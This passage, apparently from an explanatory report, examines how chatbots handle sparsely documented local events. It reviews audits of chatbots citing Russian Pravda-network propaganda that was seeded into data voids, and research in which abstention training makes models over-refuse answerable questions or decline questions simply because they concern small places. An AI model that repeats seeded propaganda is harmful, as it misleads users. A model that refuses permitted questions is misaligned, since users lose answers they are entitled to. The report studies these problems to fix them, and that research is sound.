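| Type of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Cited a Pravda site |
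|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, since successful grooming should affect prompts of every kind. The table clearly supports the view that missing coverage matters, but it doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because a propagandist who writes about details that nobody else covers would produce the same pattern. The researchers also note that people can create data voids on purpose.

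They reassure readers that disinformation gets through only if a question is highly specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. A question about the bridge or the teacher meets the first two conditions. The test was also small, covered one day, and used only English. Sadeghi reports that other researchers found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, which have fewer reliable pages to cite instead.

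### A better result in 2026

More recent chatbots resist foreign propaganda well, at least when somebody has debunked it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies since December 2025. In mid-July, they asked each of six chatbots with web access a neutral question and a leading one about every story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

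NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, though Google's did much better than Bing's.

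Some of the remaining answers mixed a false claim with a useful warning. One answer from Meta AI included the claim that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Le Point had published no such report, but a pro-Russian network had circulated a video imitating the magazine. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. A parent asking about the teacher might well stop reading before reaching a warning placed that late.

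These results are encouraging, but the test was much easier than checking a local rumour because NewsGuard had already written a fact check of every story. NPR cites unpublished work by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack that found AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Google objected that the test's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, but nearly every question about a town of 5,000 is rare.

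As in NewsGuard's earlier audits, every story was false, so the test can't show whether a chatbot that distrusts an unfamiliar site would also dismiss the only genuine report about the bridge. Companies also corrected some of the failures after NPR told them. Bing, for instance, stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft, but a town with no reporters has nobody to alert companies to such errors.

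### How much one reliable page changes

If missing pages cause many of these errors, publishing a good page should fix them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, tested this in 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after the article appeared.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before it published its fact check of the claim and six afterwards. Five of those six repeated an earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. A single fact check therefore seems to have helped in many cases. For example, after Full Fact debunked a fake photograph of a damaged aircraft window, every model that had accepted it changed its answer.

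A Full Fact article showed that a picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was AI-generated. Grok and one Gemini model used the article to correct themselves, while two other Gemini models kept calling the picture real. Those two may not have found the article, or may have found it but relied on something else.

Some corrections may also have happened because other outlets debunked the same claims in the meantime, or because chatbots sometimes change their answers by chance. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, repeated answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with each other about 17% of the time on whether to support a false claim. Full Fact's test can't separate these effects because it had no comparison group of claims that nobody had fact-checked. It also doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked.

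Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google tested the website after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online. OpenAI objected that the developer channel differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images.

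Several errors involved British towns and cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented public statements by City of York Council about flags in the city. Grok described a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a notorious parish council meeting in Handforth. However, Full Fact checked most of these claims because they were spreading widely online, and nobody will write a fact check about most rumours in a small town.

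A highway authority could also give the assistant something to find by publishing a permanent page for each closure instead of deleting the notice when the road reopens. Such a page would probably help less than a fact check, because Full Fact writes about the exact claim people are searching for, on a well-known site.

### What a found page is worth

The formula for an empty search assumed that a search never finds a report of an event that didn't happen, so a single report would prove that the event happened. To allow for false reports, let *c* be the chance that the search finds a report if the event happened, as before, and let *f* be the chance that it finds one if the event didn't. Finding a report multiplies the odds that the event happened by *c*/*f*.

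Suppose a search has a 0.15 chance of finding a report of a bridge closure if the bridge is closed, and a 0.005 chance if it isn't. Finding a report then multiplies the odds of a closure by 30. False reports are more likely in the teacher example, so suppose the chances there are 0.1 and 0.02. A report then multiplies the odds by only 5. The last column shows the result if five sites carry the same report and the assistant treats them as independent.

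| Claim | Before the search | After one report | Five copies, wrongly counted as five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed | 50% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| Police arrested the teacher | 10% | 36% | 99.7% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the error in the last column doesn't depend much on them. One dubious report leaves the arrest less likely than not. Five copies of it would push an assistant past the 99% threshold for confirming an arrest, even though they are still only one source.

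According to Sadeghi, the Pravda network produces no original reporting and republishes claims from Russian state media and other propagandists. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network's sites but repeated the same claims from other propaganda sites, so blocking the network isn't enough. An assistant needs to trace a claim to its origin as well as judge the site that carries it. ChatGPT did this in NPR's test when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

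Identical phrases, photographs, mistakes or attributions, such as "according to a post in a residents' group", suggest that reports share an origin. An assistant's own answer can become another copy of the claim. Sadeghi describes Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots to support their claims.

If a dozen sites copy the county weekly's accurate story about the bridge, the story is still as reliable as it was on the weekly's own site. Another outlet adds evidence only if it has checked something itself. For example, if a regional paper read the weekly's story and then sent a photographer to the river, its picture of the barrier is new evidence, even if the rest of the article is copied.

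## How to train and test for the right degree of doubt

An assistant that has traced a report to its origin still has to decide how much to trust it. Developers can train models to judge this better by using questions with known answers. Developers also need to test what the models learned, because a model can learn to sound doubtful without learning when doubt is justified.

### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

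Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers can encourage guessing, because every example ends with an answer, even when the model never learned the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, adjusted the examples to fit what the model knew:

1. Put each training question to the model and compare its reply with the correct answer.
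2. After the correct answer, add "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

A variant replaces the correct answer with a statement of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues measured whether models were most confident in the answers they got right. On exam questions from subjects left out of training, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 77.4 out of 100, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. But a smaller model scored lower on one set of facts, with 74.6 compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

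A model trained to admit ignorance can also decline questions it could otherwise answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to reply "I don't know" to factual questions that it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. The model then declined 91.3% of grade-school maths problems and solved 2.4%. Without this training, it solved 83.0%.

An "I don't know" label also describes what a model knew when the label was made, without access to documents. A model that learns to decline a question about the bridge should still answer it when a search returns the closure notice.

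### Ranking abstention between right and wrong

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a question, another model grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1.

A reward based only on whether the answer is right would give −1 to both "I don't know" and an invented closure date, so training would not favor abstaining over inventing a date. The table compares results under the two rewards for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over four sets of factual questions with retrieved documents.

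| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

On the one dataset that supplied the training questions, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. Across all four datasets, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than training that rewarded only right answers. Under the threshold rule, TruthRL therefore scores higher than that training if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.27 points. But if a wrong answer loses 3 points, TruthRL's total is below zero, and the model would score higher by abstaining on every question.

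Under TruthRL's reward, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds 50%. More generally, if abstaining earns *a* points, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2, so a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%. Wei and colleagues tried this on the set that supplied the training questions. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

They concluded that 0 was the best reward for abstaining. However, they judged the results by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores 3.1 per hundred questions, and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6. Before training starts, a developer therefore has to decide how much harm errors do, even though the same model may later face questions about both the bridge and the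 teacher.

### When a model stops answering

Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to abstain from everything. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves this for simplified models that lose points on average when they answer every question. Each loss makes the model less likely to answer other questions, including ones it would get right. As the model answers less often, training has fewer answers to reward, so almost nothing pushes it to start answering again. Developers usually also train a model to stay close to its original behaviour, but that pressure fades at the same time.

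In one set of experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A larger model recovered, but only late in training and in a single run. Questions about small towns could easily cause the same problem, since models get most of them wrong.

GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, can also distort the penalty. It compares each reply's score with the group average and usually divides the difference by the spread of scores. If seven replies abstain and one is wrong, dividing by the spread cancels out the size of the penalty, so losing 99 points has the same effect as losing 1. A developer who set a penalty of 99 for falsely confirming the teacher's arrest could end up with a confidence threshold of 50% instead of 99%.

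Rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors has a similar risk. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) compares the fixed reward for "I don't know" with the reward for a right answer multiplied by the model's initial success rate. In its experiments, which included grade-school maths, models kept answering whenever the reward for abstaining was the lower of the two. When it was higher, runs usually collapsed into abstention, though some survived because the model improved quickly enough. If a model starts out right about one time in ten on questions about small towns, rewarding abstention more than a tenth as much as a right answer could train it to stop answering them.

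*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower limit on the reward for abstaining, for a model that searches Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. When abstaining earned 0.05, a model that hadn't first been trained on examples of good searches abstained on 99.9% of questions.

Their alternative, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong. If that version was right with probability *p*, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*^γ, where the researchers choose γ and prefer 0.2. At that setting, the reward is about 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 for one with an 80% rate. A further adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected. For a model that had been trained to search, wrong answers fell from about 44% to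 28%, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model state its confidence in every answer, and that a separate rule then determine which answers to withhold. The same assistant could then use a low confidence threshold for the bridge and a high one for the teacher.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this called RLCR. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence that the model states. The reward is:

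*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The subtracted part is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence as exactly *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

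Some other measures of confidence don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, which reasonably imitates a thin record. The model trained with RLCR, which rewards calibration as well as correctness, answered 62.1% of questions correctly, about the same as a model rewarded for correctness alone (63.0%). Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

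On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone, and 0.40 before either kind of training. RLCR helped with unfamiliar questions, but the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Questions about small towns would probably be even less familiar.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another limit of this kind of training, which learns only from confidence values that the model already produces. A model that always states at least 90% confidence would never learn that stating 15% scores higher when it is guessing. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

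### Better abstention or better answers?

A model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors, even if it chooses badly which questions to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared TruthRL with a simple filter that answered the same share of questions. The filter generated several answers to each question and withheld a response if those answers differed too much in meaning.

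TruthRL and the filter were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline. On average, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. A model trained only for accuracy, with its answers then filtered, had an average error rate 1.5 points below TruthRL's. It did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the difference is small, but a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

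A filter that decides which of a model's answers to release may not work on a new kind of question, so a developer who tunes one on general trivia can't assume that it will work for village news. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to do this filtering. On trivia questions like those in its training, the checker released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On another set of factual questions, the checker still beat that filter but scored worse than abstaining every time.

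### Reasoning and abstention

One might expect models that reason at length before answering to notice missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asked how much of a drug to give a dog, and included the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. When a question called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, even on maths and science questions. Giving one of them more time to reason made its answers more accurate but generally didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it. The models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. They also tended to invent the missing information, much as an assistant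 might supply a closure date for the bridge. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs are too few to show that reasoning always makes models worse at abstaining. But their results show that developers need to retest a model's abstention after training it to solve harder problems.

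### Does a model follow the penalty it is given?

A developer could avoid retraining by using the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models and found almost no sensible response to the penalty.

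Moon told the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. In half the tests, Moon also told them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained.

| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, or a slight one in the wrong direction. Someone who measured only abstention could have mistaken the models' response to the wording for caution about errors.

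In another test, Moon told models the probability that their answer was right. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9, but the models' choices hardly changed. These models were small. Two larger ones responded more to supplied probabilities, but even they barely applied the threshold to their own answers.

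When Moon applied the threshold outside the model, the answer rate fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose. To do this, Moon asked the model whether its answer was correct and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. When Moon based that conversion on general trivia and applied it to questions that included many obscure subjects, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than always abstaining. A developer could make the same mistake by basing a local news assistant's conversion on general trivia.

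### An "unknown" option can cause abstention

The form of a question also affects how often models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding it to questions with four options had little effect.

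Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but a model that is 66% sure should still abstain if a wrong answer loses 3 points.

Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" caused almost as much abstention, which is harder to explain as reasonable doubt. However, one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

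The question "Did the bridge close?" also has two possible answers. A test that offers "yes", "no" and "can't tell" could make an assistant look more cautious than it would be when a haulier asks the question without listing any answers. Questions about local news differ from logic problems, so researchers would need to measure the size of the effect on them separately.

### "Small place, so decline"

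These results suggest that a model may learn to decline questions about local news because they concern small places, instead of judging the evidence for each claim. None of the experiments tested this directly.

Suppose a model answers 10% of questions on small towns correctly and is trained with TruthRL's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model earns an average of −0.8 if it answers every question, 0 if it declines them all, and 0.1 if it answers only those it gets right. It can therefore get eight ninths of the possible improvement over answering every question just by recognizing that a town is small and declining.

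Moon found something similar when training a small model to abstain. The model's choices were no better than those of a policy based on which questions are hard for other models. Moon concluded that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult, not which ones it could answer. Even this caution was fragile, because adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 93%.

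Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that AWA-RL could disproportionately encourage refusals on topics related to minority cultures or less common languages, because it rewards abstaining more when the model has usually failed. The same could happen with questions about small towns. To discourage the model from refusing just because a place is small, a developer could train it on well-documented events from villages and undocumented ones from cities, so that the size of a place doesn't predict the right response.

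Researchers could test whether the size of a place affects an assistant's judgment by giving it the same closure notice twice, once for a city and once for a village, changing only the place's name and population. If the assistant confirms the closure in the city but not in the village, the size of the place has affected its judgment.

### A test with real and invented events

LocalBench covers recorded facts, and PhantomBench focuses on things that seem not to exist. To distinguish the three views, a test needs both real and invented events, none of which appear online.

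Researchers could take real events from a highway authority's paper log, or from council minutes that nobody has scanned, then search for each one online and keep only those with no web page about them. For every real event, they would invent another of the same type, in a similar place and with the same amount of detail. The questions should cover villages, towns and cities in several languages, and assistants should answer them with and without search. Some questions should offer "can't tell" as an option, and others should be open-ended.

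Since no web page covers either the real or the invented events, a model should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If it does much better, the researchers have probably made the invented events less plausible than the real ones or written them in a different style.

Testing a model on local events with little online record can reveal unjustified denials, but the test also needs cases in which the evidence should change the answer. In some, the user would give a first-hand account. In others, the assistant could search a complete online register of closures. CROWN-QA tests this second kind of judgment on synthetic texts. The three views lead to different responses.

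| What the assistant has | Require a source | Estimate from the search | Start from the user's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty search and no register | No verdict | A probability close to the starting one | An estimate, since there is no report |
| A complete register that omits the event | No verdict under a strict rule | A denial | A denial that explains any conflict with the user's account |
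| An empty search and a first-hand account | No verdict | A higher probability | Provisional acceptance, credited to the user |

Researchers have to decide how often the invented events in a test come with first-hand accounts. If accounts are equally common for real and invented events, an account is no evidence that an event happened, and an assistant that believes accounts will do badly. If only real events have them, it can safely believe every account. A fair test would use several rates, ideally based on how often people falsely make such claims.

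*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes that benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For local events, researchers should also divide the wrong answers into false confirmations and false denials. The next table shows why, using 100 real and 100 invented events that no search can find. Its last two columns add a point for each right verdict and subtract the penalty for each wrong one.

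| Assistant's policy | False confirmations | False denials | Answer rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a verdict | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Denies whatever it can't find | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 | −200 |
| Confirms first-hand accounts, given for 70 real and 30 invented events | 30 | 0 | 50% | 40 | −20 |
| Confirms first-hand accounts, given for 95 real and 5 invented events | 5 | 0 | 50% | 90 | 80 |

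The last two rows show that whether a model should confirm a user's report depends on both how reliable such reports are and how much harm an error would do.

### Scoring probabilities with the Brier score

The assistant should also give the probability that each event is real, even when it gives no verdict. The test's Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the correct answers, counting a real event as 1 and an invented one as 0.

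| Probability given | Score on 100 real events | Score on 100 invented events | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to every event | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% to every event | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.4525 |
| 70% to real events, 30% to invented ones | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An assistant that treats every empty search as strong evidence against the event would give each event a 5% chance of having happened. It would score almost perfectly on the invented events but much worse overall than an assistant that always gives 50%.

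The assistant in the last row separates every real event from every invented one, but it is badly calibrated because all the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. The assistant that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on this test but can't tell real events from invented ones. As Terven and colleagues point out, a better Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration, so researchers should report calibration separately.

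A Brier score of 0.09 would also require information that an empty search doesn't provide. Suppose users give first-hand accounts of 70 real events and 30 invented ones. An assistant that gives each event a 70% chance of being real would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.21. If an assistant did much better than that on events with no online record, the researchers should check whether the questions contain clues about which events are real.

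The overall score also depends on the mix of events. If only 5% of the events were real, always saying 5% would score 0.0475, while always saying 50% would still score 0.25. Researchers should publish separate scores for real and invented events so that others can reweight them for a more realistic mix. They should also tell the assistant what share of events is real, or let it infer this from examples, so that the test doesn't penalize it for starting from a different probability.

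### Why such a test is hard to build

It is hard to show that an event did not happen. The lack of a web page is not enough, because the test also uses real events that left no page. Researchers could choose a bridge whose authority logs every closure, pick a spring when the log shows none, and ask a bus company that uses the bridge to confirm that it stayed open. This works for closures and permitted marches but not for a small vigil that nobody logged. If 5 of the 100 "invented" events did happen, an assistant that knew this and confirmed them would be marked wrong five times.

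Accusations also raise privacy problems. A court archive may contain an arrest that no newspaper reported, or a charge that prosecutors later dropped. Putting the person's name in a question sends the accusation to an AI company, which may store it. Researchers could use invented people, but then they could measure only false confirmations, and an invented name may belong to a real person. A safer substitute is a harmless claim about a volunteer, such as that they won a prize at the village show. But models may be more cautious about crimes than about prizes, so the results might not apply to the teacher.

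The test also needs many events. If an assistant denies 10 of 100 real events, the margin of error on that 10% rate is about six percentage points. Dividing the 100 events by three sizes of place and four languages would create 12 groups with only eight or nine events each. Having 100 real and 100 invented events in every group would require 2,400 events, and most of the real ones would come from archives that somebody has to visit.

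Publishing the questions would create an online record of the events. A later search could find the real events and might also return an invented closure as if it were news. The contest over "nigritude ultramarine" showed that one page can be enough to dominate the results for a phrase that appears nowhere else. Researchers could instead publish their method and a few retired questions, and keep the rest private. Before each new run, they could search for every event again and replace any that had since appeared online. Outsiders couldn't check the private questions, so an independent institution would have to hold the list and run the test.
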